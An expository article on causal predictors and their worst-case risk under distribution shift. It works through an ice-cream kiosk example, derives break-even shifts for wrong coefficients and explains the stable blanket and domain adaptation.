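# Worst-case risk of predictors built on a wrong set of causes

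## What does regressing an outcome on its causes promise?

A causal predictor is a statistical model that forecasts an outcome from its direct causes alone, ignoring even variables that track the outcome more closely. Such models are of interest because people often use a model on data that differ from the data they fitted it to, a situation called distribution shift. Ordinary regression exploits any correlation in the training data, and many correlations disappear when circumstances change. The relation between an outcome and its causes tends to last longer. A causal predictor keeps the same average error however strongly someone disturbs the causes, and no other predictor has a smaller worst-case error, provided two fairly strict conditions hold. The analyst must have the right list of causes, and no unmeasured variable can drive both the causes and the outcome. Economists worked out the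 core of this idea in the 1940s, and since about 2015 statisticians and machine-learning researchers have turned it into theorems about prediction.

### A kiosk in four equations

Suppose a supplier wants to estimate how many ice creams a kiosk sells each day, Y, without seeing its books. The supplier can observe the afternoon temperature X₁, the price X₂, and the number of wrappers in the bin beside the kiosk at closing time, X₃. Take every variable as a deviation from its average, and let these equations generate the data:

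X₁ = ε₁  
X₂ = 0.05 X₁ + ε₂  
Y = 6 X₁ − 50 X₂ + ε  
X₃ = Y + ε₃

The owner adds five cents to the price for each extra degree. Each extra degree raises sales by six ice creams, and each extra ten cents lowers them by five. The wrapper count roughly matches sales, but some customers carry their wrappers home. The ε terms are independent noise.

A structural causal model is a set of equations like these, which give each variable as a function of its direct causes and its own noise. A variable's direct causes are called its parents, so temperature and price are the parents of sales. A variable that the outcome influences, directly or through other variables, is a descendant of the outcome, so the wrapper count is a descendant of sales. The causal coefficients are β = (6, −50, 0), and b stands for the coefficients of whatever predictor the supplier uses.

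The direction of the equations matters. Algebraically, the last line could also be written Y = X₃ − ε₃, but putting more wrappers in the bin doesn't sell more ice cream. The direction gets its meaning from interventions, which change the equations of one or more variables and leave the other equations as they were. If head office fixes the price, a constant replaces the second equation. If the city starts emptying the bin at noon, the fourth equation changes and the other three stay the same. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) point out in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* that changing a variable's equation usually alters the distribution of its children and never that of its parents.

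An environment is a setting with its own data distribution. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives the examples of ten countries, or successive blocks of time in an economic series. For the kiosk, an environment could be a town or a summer. Bühlmann separates the environments in the training data from the usually much larger collection in which the predictor has to work, such as all the other countries or all future periods. In each environment e, a linear predictor has a risk, its expected squared error E[(Yᵉ − b·Xᵉ)²]. Its worst-case risk is its largest risk over a stated set of environments, and the minimax predictor is the one with the smallest worst-case risk. A predictor that is minimax over one set of environments can be a poor choice over another.

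### The guarantee

Under Bühlmann's conditions, an environment can change the covariates in any way, but it cannot act directly on Y or change the mechanism that leads from the covariates to Y. Y = f(parents, ε) holds in every environment, with the same f, the same distribution of ε, and ε independent of the parents. The independence requirement excludes hidden confounders, which are unmeasured variables that influence both a covariate and the outcome.

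The function f and the distribution of ε determine the conditional distribution of Y given its parents. Neither depends on the environment, so this conditional distribution is the same in every environment. A set of covariates with this property is called an invariant set. When the conditions hold, the parents are always an invariant set, but there may be others.

The regression of Y on its parents is therefore the same function in every environment. In *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) distinguish between additive and non-additive noise when considering its error. If the noise is additive, Y = g(parents) + ε, the prediction error is ε and the risk is Var(ε) in every environment. If ε in the kiosk example has a standard deviation of 20 ice creams, the forecast 6X₁ − 50X₂ has a risk of 400 in a normal summer, in a heatwave, after the price doubles,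 and in a town with no bins. Without additive noise, the risk can change between environments. For example, if sales are more erratic on hot days, a hot summer brings larger errors even though the regression function is still correct.

### Why no rival does better in the worst case

A constant risk could still be high, so optimality needs a separate argument. Let ε₃ also have a standard deviation of 20. The best forecast from all three covariates is then the midpoint between the parent-based forecast and the wrapper count. Its training risk is 200, half that of the forecast from the parents alone.

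An intervention could replace the wrapper count with a random number unrelated to anything else, leaving weather, prices and sales unchanged. For each value of that number, the rival's forecast is a function of temperature and price alone, and the conditional mean 6X₁ − 50X₂ has the smallest expected squared error of all such functions. The rival's risk under this intervention is therefore at least 400, and so is its worst-case risk. The parent predictor's worst-case risk is exactly 400. This argument holds however the rival uses the wrapper count, so no rival has a lower worst-case risk than the parent predictor.

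Rojas-Carulla and colleagues proved the general version, which assumes neither additive noise nor a constant risk. For an invariant set S, they allow every test distribution in which Y given S has the same conditional distribution as in training, subject to a technical condition on densities. For any such distribution Q, there is another allowed distribution, P, that keeps the joint distribution of Y and the covariates in S, and the distribution of the remaining covariates, but makes the remaining covariates independent of Y and S. Under P no predictor beats the regression on S, and that regression has the same risk under P as under Q. So whatever risk the regression on S has in one environment, any other predictor has at least that much risk in some environment.

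The theorem's value depends on its set of test distributions, which is very large and is determined by the choice of S. Kühne and colleagues stress that the interventions possible in an application do not depend on which covariates the analyst picked. If nobody can interfere with the bins, the scrambling intervention is impossible, and a predictor that uses the wrappers may well do better. The theorem also assumes that invariance extends to the test environment. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge that training data cannot test this assumption, and they doubt that any nontrivial result about unseen environments is possible without one like it.

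### From Haavelmo to transfer learning

The idea is much older than the theorem. In a 1943 paper on simultaneous equations, the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo considered a government that decides to hold national income at a given level. Pearl (2014) recounts in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus* that Haavelmo added an adjustable term for government spending to the equation that determines income, and kept the equations for consumption and private investment. Pearl regards changing one equation and leaving the others intact as the basis of every current formalism for causal inference. In 1960 Robert Strotz and Herman Wold simplified the method by deleting the equation instead of changing it, and in the 1990s this became the deletion of arrows from a causal graph.

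In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, Haavelmo (1944) asked why some relations survive change while others break. Haavelmo called the surviving relations "autonomous", a term borrowed from a 1938 memorandum by Ragnar Frisch. For example, speed tests of a car on a flat, dry road would give a very accurate relation between pressure on the throttle and maximum speed. A driver could use this relation, but it could fail as soon as any working part of the car changed. The laws of friction and thermodynamics are far more autonomous because they describe parts of the mechanism whatever happens in the other parts.

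Haavelmo used the term "confluent" for a relation derived by combining several others. Such a relation is never more autonomous than the relations it combines, and usually less so. The midpoint forecast at the kiosk is confluent because it combines the equation for sales with the equation for wrappers, and it holds only while both do. Two of Haavelmo's qualifications still hold. A relation is autonomous only with respect to a class of changes, which has to be specified. And we cannot identify the autonomous relations in a system by logic; finding them is "a matter of intuition and factual knowledge; it is an art."

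Researchers thus knew early that causes give invariance. According to Bühlmann, nobody used invariance across environments to find causes until Jonas Peters and colleagues did so in 2016, perhaps because large data sets had by then made invariance much easier to detect. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, whose final version appeared in 2018, used the same property in transfer learning, which carries knowledge from one task to another. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2019) states the linear form of the result that later work usually cites, namely that β minimises the worst-case risk over all interventions on subsets of the variables other than Y. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2021) treats this result as well known and extends it to models with hidden variables.

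### Where the guarantee stops

The most practical objection is that a forecast from the parents alone can be less accurate when shifts are limited in size. Suppose the cleaners remove s wrappers a day. The risk of the midpoint forecast becomes 200 + s²/4, which stays below the parent forecast's 400 until s reaches about 28. A supplier who relies on the parents alone accepts twice the squared error on every ordinary day to guard against a disturbance that may never come. Rothenhäusler and colleagues note that the gap in training performance can be large and that real perturbations are seldom arbitrarily strong. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, likewise describe the causal model as conservative, with subpar predictions on moderately perturbed data. Kühne and colleagues found the same tradeoff in a simulated linear system where an adversary chose the intervention.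 The predictor that used every covariate did well when interventions were weak, but its error rose steeply as they grew stronger, while the parent predictor's error stayed flat.

The guarantee also lapses if the outcome's own equation changes. Suppose a rival kiosk opens across the road, customers become more sensitive to price, and the price coefficient changes from −50 to −80. Knowing the parents does not protect against that. The economist Robert Lucas made a famous criticism of this kind in 1976, attributing the failures of macroeconomic forecasting models to equations that shifted whenever the policy regime did. Pearl answers that the fault then lies in the question, because an analyst who wants to know the effect of a policy should model all of its side effects, including those on other equations. That seems logically right, but it is little help to a forecaster when nobody foresaw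 the side effect.

Finally, the theorem concerns the true regression function, and an analyst has only an estimate of it. When Kühne and colleagues repeated their simulation with a nonlinear system and predictors fitted to finite samples, the parent predictor's error was no longer perfectly flat, because the adversary could push the covariates towards regions where the fitted function was wrong. Larger training samples made the error curve more stable. More data of the same kind do not help if the shift carries the parents outside the training range, say to 45 degrees when the records stop at 32. Christiansen and colleagues show that predicting well outside that range requires strong assumptions about the shape of the function, for instance that it continues in a straight line, as it does in a linear model.

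### Three ways to get the causes wrong

These limits apply even to an analyst who has the correct parents. Often the analyst can't be sure which variables are the parents, even for equipment that people built. Kühne and colleagues worked with a laboratory light tunnel whose makers had published partial information about its causal graph. Statistical tests rejected several independencies that a natural reading of the graph implied, and the team suspects an unmeasured influence on the sensors, such as background lighting.

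One possible error is including a descendant of the outcome among the causes. If the supplier adds the wrapper count to the regression and the city then begins emptying the bin at noon, the forecasts will drop even though sales have not.

The set can also be wrong because it omits a parent (a direct cause). If the supplier leaves out temperature, the regression attributes part of the heat's effect to the price, because the owner charges more on hot days. The forecasts then fail when head office fixes the price.

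The third error, a missed confounder, can occur even when every measured parent is in the set. Suppose the owner raises the price on days with a football match nearby, when the crowd also buys more ice cream. The match is a missing cause too, but unlike the temperature, nobody records it, so the supplier cannot add it. An intervention on the price leaves the distribution of sales given temperature, price and matches unchanged, but it can change the distribution given temperature and price alone, so the measured parents no longer form an invariant set. Bühlmann and Ćevid (2020), in *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity*, give the resulting bias in a linear model as Cov(X)⁻¹Cov(X, H)δ, where H is the confounder and δ its effect on the outcome.

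In a linear model, each of these errors gives the supplier coefficients b that differ from β, so a strong enough intervention on the covariates can push the squared error past any bound.

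## How fast does worst-case risk grow when a predictor's coefficients are wrong?

When a linear predictor has wrong coefficients, its squared error usually grows with the square of the shift. If the coefficient on one covariate is off by 0.3, moving that covariate by t adds 0.09t² to the risk, so a shift ten times as large adds a hundred times as much risk. Whether the predictor ends up worse than the causal one also depends on how much lower its risk was before the shift.

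### The formula

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, describe every environment with two equations:

X = A + η  
Y = βᵀX + ξ

A is the shift, and only its distribution differs between environments. η is the variation that the covariates have in every environment, and ξ is everything other than the covariates that affects Y. Both have mean zero, and A is independent of them, but η and ξ may be correlated with each other. A hidden confounder makes them correlated, and so does a covariate that is a descendant of the outcome, as at the kiosk, where the noise in sales passes into the wrapper count.

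The derivation takes a few lines. The prediction error is

Y − bᵀX = (β − b)ᵀA + (β − b)ᵀη + ξ.

Square this and take the average. The products of A with the noise terms average to zero, because A is independent of them and they have mean zero. That leaves

(β − b)ᵀE[AAᵀ](β − b) + (β − b)ᵀΣ_η(β − b) + 2(β − b)ᵀΣ_ηξ + σ_ξ².

Here Σ_η is the covariance matrix of η, Σ_ηξ lists the covariances of η with ξ, and σ_ξ² is the variance of ξ. Only E[AAᵀ], the second moment of the shift, changes between environments. It combines the shift's mean and variance, so a steady shift of t and a random shift of plus or minus t raise the risk equally. Now suppose that this second moment cannot exceed a matrix M in any direction. The risk is largest when it equals M, so the worst-case risk is

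**(β − b)ᵀ(Σ_η + M)(β − b) + 2(β − b)ᵀΣ_ηξ + σ_ξ².**

The last term, σ_ξ², is the noise that remains even with the causal coefficients. If b = β, the other terms vanish, so σ_ξ² is also the causal predictor's risk under any shift of this kind. The part with Σ_η is the risk that coefficient errors add under ordinary variation in the covariates, and the part with M is the risk they add under the shift. Only the middle term can be negative, which happens when using the covariates to help predict ξ reduces the risk. This term does not grow with the shift.

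### Direction matters as much as size

Suppose the shift has size t and direction u, a unit vector. The term with M is then t²((β − b)ᵀu)², where (β − b)ᵀu is the coefficient error along the shift. If this error is zero, the risk does not change as t grows.

Suppose the true coefficients are β = (1, 0.5) and the predictor uses b = (1, 0.8). The covariates are independent with unit variance, the noise variance is 1, and there is no confounding. Shifting the second covariate by t gives a risk of 1 + 0.09(1 + t²), which is 1.09 with no shift, 1.45 at t = 2 and 10.09 at t = 10. Shifting the first covariate leaves the risk at 1.09, because b has the right coefficient there.

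A includes the knock-on effects of an intervention, so the direction is easy to misjudge when covariates influence each other. A heatwave that adds u degrees at the kiosk also raises the price by 0.05u, and sales and the wrapper count by 3.5u each. The midpoint forecast has coefficients (3, −25, 0.5) where the causal ones are (6, −50, 0). All three are wrong, but their errors cancel under the heatwave: 3u − 1.25u − 1.75u = 0. The heatwave therefore leaves the risk unchanged, which shows that the number of wrong coefficients is a poor guide to how fragile a predictor is. Removing wrappers does raise the risk, because nothing cancels the error of 0.5 on the wrapper count.

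### The break-even shift

In the two-covariate example b is worse than β at every shift, including none. For b to win anywhere, the middle term of the formula has to be negative enough to outweigh the everyday cost of the coefficient errors. Let G be the resulting advantage, the causal predictor's risk minus the risk of b when there is no shift. The break-even shift is the size at which the two risks are equal:

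t* = √G / |(β − b)ᵀu|.

The predictor b is more accurate than β below t* and less accurate above it. If G is negative, b is never more accurate than β. If G is positive and the coefficient error along u is zero, b is always at least as accurate as β.

If the example also has a hidden confounder that gives the second covariate's noise a covariance of 0.3 with ξ, least squares on unshifted data gives exactly b = (1, 0.8), and this predictor's risk is 0.91 + 0.09t².

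| Shift t in the second covariate | b, no confounding | b, with confounding | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.09 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.45 | 1.27 | 1 |
| 10 | 10.09 | 9.91 | 1 |

The break-even shift is 1, which is also the standard deviation of the covariate's noise, η. With a single covariate, least squares on unshifted data always breaks even at a shift of one standard deviation of η, however strong the confounding. Stronger confounding increases both the advantage of least squares on unshifted data and the rate at which its error grows with the shift, and the two effects offset each other.

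When the training data already contain some shifts, the break-even point is at a larger shift. In an example by Rothenhäusler and colleagues, the causal coefficient is 1 and has a risk of 5 at every shift. In training, X moves up or down by 1 at random, and least squares gives a coefficient of 5/3. From their equations, its risk at shift t is about 3.2 + 0.44t², so it beats the causal coefficient up to a shift of 2. Removing the variation due to the training shifts before fitting gives a coefficient of 2 and a risk of 3 + t². With no shift, this predictor has a slightly lower risk than least squares on the original data, but it breaks even with the causal coefficient at a shift of about 1.4.

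For a known M, the same formula also gives the coefficients with the smallest worst-case risk, which Kostin, Gnecco and Yang show are β + (Σ_η + M)⁻¹Σ_ηξ. In the confounded example, the best second coefficient is 0.8 with no shift, 0.56 for shifts up to 2, and 0.503 for shifts up to 10. If η and ξ are uncorrelated, β is best for every M.

The break-even shift also depends on which model the regression is compared with. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, study an outcome with two causes and two effects, where both causes and one of the effects shift by t. A regression on all four covariates has a risk of 1/3 + t²/9. A regression on the causes alone has a constant risk of 1, which is lower once t exceeds about 2.4. Adding the undisturbed effect to the causes reduces the constant risk to 1/2 and the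 break-even shift to about 1.2.

An analyst seldom knows how large the coming shift will be, but a few labelled cases from the new environment can show which side of the break-even point it is on. The same team proved that choosing correctly between two such models takes on the order of 1/Δ cases, where Δ is the difference between their risks, plus a minimum that depends on the number of covariates. No method can choose reliably with many fewer than 1/Δ cases. Far beyond break-even, Δ grows with t², so the better model becomes easier to identify as the risk added by a wrong choice increases. The choice is hard close to break-even, but a wrong one adds little risk there.

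Added noise can produce a break-even point too. In *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, Zuo and Wang (2026) simulate an outcome with one recorded cause, one unrecorded cause, and a third variable that is a proxy for the unrecorded one. Noise in the recorded cause never changed whether including the proxy improved predictions, because the noise also reached the proxy and its effects cancelled in the comparison. Enough noise in the proxy itself made including it harmful. For a model fitted to undisturbed data, their equations give a break-even point when the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, compared with 1.7 for the proxy itself.

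### Estimating the growth without knowing β

The analyst may not know β, which the formula requires, but data from two environments can show how fast a given predictor's risk grows. If one environment is unshifted and the other has shift A, the risk of b differs between them by exactly (β − b)ᵀE[AAᵀ](β − b). Kania and Wit, in *Causal Regularization* (2022), use this difference to extrapolate to larger shifts. Suppose the predictor in the first example has a risk of 1.09 in an unshifted town and 1.45 in a town where the shift is 2. A shift of 10 in the same direction has 25 times the second moment, so the predicted risk is 1.09 + 25 × 0.36 = 10.09. Their proof requires the shift to be uncorrelated with the noise, a slightly weaker condition than independence.

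Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, drop the causal model. They take any two environments and consider all distributions whose second moments stay within a bound built from the average of the two environments and the differences between them. Because the squared error of a linear predictor depends only on second moments, its worst-case risk is again a constant plus a quadratic penalty, which grows in proportion to the size of the allowed difference. The penalty measures the distance from whatever coefficients best account for the differences between the two environments. Those are the causal coefficients only under extra invariance conditions, so we can infer little about causation from quadratic growth alone.

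### When the relation is not linear

For a nonlinear causal function f and any predictor g, Christiansen and colleagues split the risk under an intervention on the covariates in a similar way. If Y = f(X) + ξ, then

E[(Y − g(X))²] = E[(f(X) − g(X))²] + E[ξ²] + 2E[ξ(f(X) − g(X))].

The first term is the gap between the predictor and the causal function at the covariate values the intervention produces. The second is constant. The third comes from the dependence between the covariates and ξ, and it disappears if the intervention breaks that dependence, for example if head office sets prices by lottery. Without the third term, no g can have a lower risk than f. So f is minimax if the possible interventions include one that breaks the dependence.

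The risk can grow faster or slower than quadratically, depending on the shapes of f and g. If f is quadratic and g is linear, the gap between them eventually grows with the square of the shift, and the risk grows with the fourth power of the shift. If f and g both level off, the risk does too.

The decomposition also limits how far a predictor g can be from f if its worst-case risk is no higher than that of f. For such a g, the third term must offset the first in every environment. The third term is at most twice the standard deviation of ξ times the root-mean-square gap between g and f, so that gap cannot exceed two standard deviations of ξ, or 40 ice creams at the kiosk. Christiansen and colleagues state this as a bound of 4Var(ξ) on the mean squared gap. They also show that a minimax g can do worse than f once the actual interventions go beyond the set it was chosen for, so choosing g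 relies on an assumption about the size of the shift.

### Where the formula fails

Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* that the corresponding result for anchor regression relies on the shift being independent of the noise. Many real interventions violate this condition. If the owner starts adding ten cents per degree instead of five, the change in price depends on the weather, which is part of η. Someone who could see the noise and choose the shift accordingly would raise the risk more. In the unconfounded example, the worst such shift of average size 2 would raise it to (√1.09 + 0.6)² ≈ 2.70 instead of 1.45. The risk still grows quadratically for large shifts, but it starts growing sooner. The causal predictor's risk stays at 1.

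The model also excludes shifts that act directly on Y or on a hidden cause, because these change ξ. The formula gives the risk only when β is known. If the training data contain no shift in some direction, we may not be able to determine the coefficient error in that direction from them.

The risk cannot grow without limit if the loss is bounded. Kühne and colleagues also treat yes-or-no outcomes, which they score with the Brier score, the squared difference between the outcome and a predicted probability. This score never exceeds 1. A bounded outcome alone does not limit the risk, because a linear predictor can still make arbitrarily large predictions.

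The size of the shift can also have a limit. In *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) consider a model that diagnoses a disease partly from whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test. In the worst case, doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones, so the testing policy cannot shift any further. They approximate the loss with a quadratic for small shifts, but the loss varies less regularly over larger ones. Even with a limit, the loss can be high. A forecast of 50% for every patient has a Brier score of 0.25 in any environment, and a predictor can score up to four times that, reaching the maximum of 1.

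## When does including an effect of the outcome help or harm prediction?

Including an effect of the outcome improves a forecast as long as the outcome keeps producing that effect in the same way. At the kiosk, the wrapper count halved the supplier's risk and did harm only when someone interfered with the bin. A smaller model, with one cause and one effect, shows how large the interference has to be to make the forecast worse.

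### One cause and one effect

Let these equations generate the data:

Y = X₁ + ε  
X₂ = Y + ε₂

The noise terms ε and ε₂ are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. X₁ is the parent of Y, and X₂ is its child. The prediction from the parent alone is X₁, which has error ε and risk 1. Least squares on both covariates gives 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂, which has error (ε − ε₂)/2 and risk 0.5.

If a shift intervention adds v to X₂, the outcome stays the same but the forecast moves by v/2, so the risk becomes 0.5 + 0.25v². Predicting from the parent alone is better once |v| exceeds √2 (about 1.41).

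A shift of u in the parent, X₁, does no harm because the forecast and the outcome both rise by u. Half of the forecast's rise comes directly from X₁ and half comes through the child, X₂. If something cuts the link between the outcome and X₂, so that X₂ becomes pure noise, the forecast rises by only 0.5u and the same shift adds u²/4 to the risk.

The break-even point follows a simple rule. Let k be the coefficient that least squares gives the child. Adding the child lowers the risk by k² times the variance that X₂ still has when X₁ is known, and the shift raises the risk by k²v². The k² cancels, so the two are equal when

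**v² = Var(X₂ given X₁).**

Here that variance is 1 + 1 = 2. For the wrapper count it is 400 + 400 = 800, which gives the 28 wrappers found earlier. The rule also holds when an analyst adds a child to a longer list of covariates in a linear model, provided that the variance is conditional on all of them and the shift affects no other covariate on the list.

The more accurately a child predicts the outcome, therefore, the smaller the shift that makes including it harmful. If ε₂ has a variance of 9, including the child lowers the risk only to 0.9, but the shift must exceed about 3.2 before including it does harm. If the variance is 0.25, the risk falls to 0.2, but any shift above about 1.1 makes including the child harmful.

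### How much weight should the child get?

The analyst can also keep the child but give it less weight. A forecast with weight k on the child and 1 − k on the parent has a risk of (1 − k)² + k² + k²v². If v² can be at most V, k = 1/(2 + V) minimizes the worst-case risk.

| Largest shift | Best weight on the child | Worst-case risk with that weight | Worst-case risk with equal weights | Parent alone |
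|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.50 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 6.75 | 1 |

For any finite bound on the shift, a small weight on the child gives a lower worst-case risk than no weight, though the gain soon becomes negligible as the bound grows. Dropping the child is best only if the shift is unbounded.

Least squares gives the same weights when the training data contain shifts of the right size. Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, pool environments in which the shift in X₂ has variance V, and get a coefficient of exactly 1/(2 + V) on the child. They also prove, for linear models in general, that the coefficients on unstable children shrink to zero as the training shifts grow without limit. Weaker training shifts usually leave some weight on those children, so an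 analyst who trains on mild shifts and expects severe ones has to remove the children deliberately.

These figures assume that the shift is unrelated to the noise. If the noise is normal and someone who can see it pushes X₂ in the most damaging direction, the equal-weights forecast matches the parent alone at a push of about 0.68 instead of 1.41, and above about 1.25 the parent alone is the best linear predictor.

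### The stable blanket

When an outcome has several effects, only some may be safe to include. Pfister and colleagues introduced the stable blanket, which identifies the safe ones in any causal graph without hidden variables or cycles.

The stable blanket is built from the Markov blanket, which consists of the outcome's parents, its children, and the children's other parents. Given these variables, no other covariate adds information about the outcome. The Markov blanket gives the best forecast in a fixed environment, but it may include children that interventions can alter. To get the stable blanket, the analyst removes every child that interventions act on directly, along with all its descendants. Kühne and colleagues call the removed variables forbidden descendants. The stable blanket consists of the parents, the remaining children, and those children's other parents. If there are no interventions,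 it equals the Markov blanket. If interventions can act on every variable except the outcome, only the parents remain.

The predictor has to exclude descendants of a disturbed child because the disturbance affects them too. If the kiosk owner pays a cleaner per wrapper, tampering with the bin makes the cleaner's pay as misleading as the wrapper count.

Measuring a child's other parents can make an unsafe child usable as a covariate when those parents are the source of a disturbance. Suppose the city's cleaners log how many wrappers they remove. The log alone contains no information about sales, but the supplier can add the logged number back to the count. A change in the cleaners' habits then affects the logged variable but not the equation that links wrappers to sales and removals, so both the count and the log belong in the stable blanket. Without the log, the count is a forbidden descendant.

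In *Stable predictions for health related anticausal prediction tasks affected by selection biases*, Chaibub Neto, Snyder and colleagues (2020) use a related correction to predict a disease from its symptoms. A factor such as age can affect the symptoms directly, and its association with the disease differs between hospitals. Removing the effect of age from the training data alone is not enough, because it remains in the new patients' symptoms. In simulations with increasingly shifted test sets, subtracting the estimated effect from both training and test features gave more stable errors. The correction requires the new patients' ages, and the effects of age and disease on the symptoms must stay the same.

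### Better than the parents in every environment

Pfister and colleagues showed that the stable blanket has the smallest average risk among invariant sets. Kühne and colleagues proved the stronger result that, in every environment, the predictor based on the stable blanket has the smallest risk of all predictors that avoid the forbidden descendants. This holds because, given the stable blanket, the other permitted covariates add no information about the outcome, and the best forecast from the blanket is the same function in every environment. A predictor based on the parents also avoids the forbidden descendants, so its risk is at least as high as that of the stable blanket predictor in every environment.

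This result treats the environment as fixed, but people may react to the predictor. Kühne and colleagues give the example of an insurer whose prices depend on a car's safety features and its colour. A customer who adds safety features lowers both the premium and the chance of a claim, while one who picks a different colour may lower only the premium. They model this as a game in which a leader publishes a predictor and a follower then chooses an intervention.

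The stable blanket still provably does at least as well as the parents against two kinds of follower. The first tries to maximise the leader's error. The second wants a high (or low) average prediction and may incur a penalty for intervening. In every environment, both predictors' average prediction equals the average outcome, so the second follower makes the same choice whichever predictor the leader uses.

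If the follower has other goals, the order can reverse, because the choice of predictor can change which environment occurs. In one of their examples with two possible environments, the parent predictor has Brier scores of 1/4 and 2/9, and the stable-blanket predictor has 1/4 and 0. A follower who wants the average squared prediction to be small picks the second environment against the parent predictor and the first against the stable blanket. The leader then does better with the parent predictor, at 2/9 against 1/4, even though the stable blanket is at least as good in both environments.

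### What happened in simulated games

Kühne and colleagues simulated systems with five covariates and found that strong interventions ruined the all-variable predictor but not the parent predictor. X₁ and X₂ are parents of Y, X₃ is a child that nobody can shift, X₄ is a child that the follower can shift, and X₅ is an effect of X₄. The follower can shift X₁ and X₄ by at most b, the intervention bound. A neural network sets the shifts, either to maximise the leader's squared error or to minimise the average prediction. The shift in X₄ can depend on Y.

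In the linear version, the team computed the exact regression functions, so there was no estimation error. Their equations give risks without interventions of 0.16 for the parents, about 0.083 for the stable blanket (X₁, X₂ and X₃), and about 0.016 for all five covariates. As b grew, the risks of the parents and the stable blanket both stayed constant. The all-variable predictor's risk without interventions is about a fifth of the stable blanket's, but a constant shift of about 0.45 in X₄ is enough to make the two equal, and a follower who reacts to the outcome needs a shift no larger than that.

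In the nonlinear version, the stable blanket again beat the parent predictor at every bound, and the all-variable predictor was again unstable, even when trained on 50,000 cases instead of 1,000. The stable blanket's error rose somewhat with b, and about 80% of the increase between b = 0.25 and b = 1 was a real change in risk rather than estimation error. The follower pushed X₁ down in most cases, which moved Y to values where X₃ is less informative, since X₃ almost stops responding to Y when Y is near −0.7. The parent predictor's true risk stayed at 0.16.

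The team found a similar ordering in its light tunnel. *Robust Optimization in Causal Models and G-Causal Normalizing Flows* (2025) simulates many random interventions of growing strength. The performance of a regressor that used non-parents deteriorated first in the least favourable cases, which suggests that an analyst who looks only at the median could miss the problem.

### Can a forbidden descendant still be useful?

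The stable blanket is the best of the predictors that avoid the forbidden descendants. Whether it has the smallest worst-case risk among all predictors depends on how strong the interventions can be. Kühne and colleagues give a general sufficient condition for it to do so. For every possible environment, there must be another in which the stable blanket has the same distribution but the forbidden descendants add no information about the outcome beyond the permitted covariates. In this second environment, no predictor has lower risk than the stable blanket, whose risk is the same in both. This is the scrambling argument from the kiosk example, except that the set of environments no longer depends on the analyst's choice of covariates.

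The condition holds if interventions can replace all the disturbed children with pure noise at once, and no undisturbed child of the outcome lies downstream of a disturbed one. It also holds if interventions approach this situation as they grow stronger. In the model with one cause and one effect, X₂ loses its information about Y as its random shifts grow without limit. If the shifts are at most 1, X₂ remains informative, so the condition fails, and the table shows that keeping X₂ is better.

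The requirement that children be undisturbed is easy to overlook. Suppose Y records whether a patient has a disease, which half of all patients do. A hospital sends each patient to one of two machines, and X₂ records which one. The reading X₁ is always right on the first machine and wrong with probability p on the second, where p is below one half. Patients with the disease may be more likely to go to one machine, and the hospital can change this policy at any time. This makes X₂ a disturbed child of Y, and X₁ is downstream of X₂. The stable blanket must exclude both, so it is empty, and a predictor based on it forecasts 50% for everyone, with a Brier score of 1/4.

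That forecast makes poor use of a good test. A better forecast treats readings from the first machine as correct, and gives a probability of 1 − p after a positive reading from the second machine and p after a negative one. Kühne and colleagues, who constructed the abstract version of this example, show that the better forecast has a Brier score of at most p(1 − p) under any policy, which is 0.09 for p = 0.1. The hospital can change who goes to which machine, but this doesn't change how accurate the machines are.

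The linear case works the same way. Suppose we add a third covariate, X₃ = Y + X₂ + ε₃, to the small model, where ε₃ also has variance 1, and anyone can set X₂ however they like without knowing ε₃. X₃ − X₂ always equals Y + ε₃, so the forecast 0.5X₁ + 0.5(X₃ − X₂) has a risk of 0.5 in every environment, while the stable blanket, which is just X₁, has a risk of 1.

Kühne and colleagues proved that every causal graph in which an undisturbed child of the outcome lies downstream of a disturbed child allows a system where the stable blanket is not optimal. But every graph also allows systems where the stable blanket is optimal, for instance because the parents determine the outcome exactly. The graph alone therefore cannot show whether including the descendant would improve on the stable blanket, and "forbidden" is too strong a word for it when the analyst knows exactly how it arises.

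Xiang (2026) shows in *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* that when some variables are hidden, a stable set may not exist, and that when one does, there may be several candidates. Kühne and colleagues give an example with two candidate sets. Which set predicts better depends on the strength of one effect, even though the graph stays the same.

### Using unlabelled data from the new environment

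So far, the analyst has had to choose a predictor without any data from the new environment. But the new covariates often arrive before the outcomes, as when a hospital has scans but no confirmed diagnoses yet. *Domain adaptation under structural causal models* (Chen and Bühlmann, 2020) shows that such unlabelled data can make effects of the outcome useful even after a large shift.

In one of their examples, the outcome has a variance of 0.2 and no recorded causes. X₁ and X₂ are each the outcome plus noise, X₃ is noise alone, and each noise term has a variance of 0.1. A shift adds 1 to all three covariates in the source data, where the outcomes are known, and subtracts 1 in the target data, where the outcomes are unknown.

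| Predictor | Risk in the source data | Risk in the target data |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares fitted to the source | 0.040 | 2.600 |
| Causal predictor (a constant here) | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Domain invariant projection | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| Least squares fitted to the target, using its outcomes | 2.600 | 0.040 |

Domain invariant projection is least squares restricted so that the average forecast is the same in the source and target data. Checking this requires only the covariates. Here it gives weights of 2/7, 2/7 and −4/7, which add up to zero, so a shift that moves all three covariates equally cancels out. X₃ is unrelated to the outcome, but it measures the shift.

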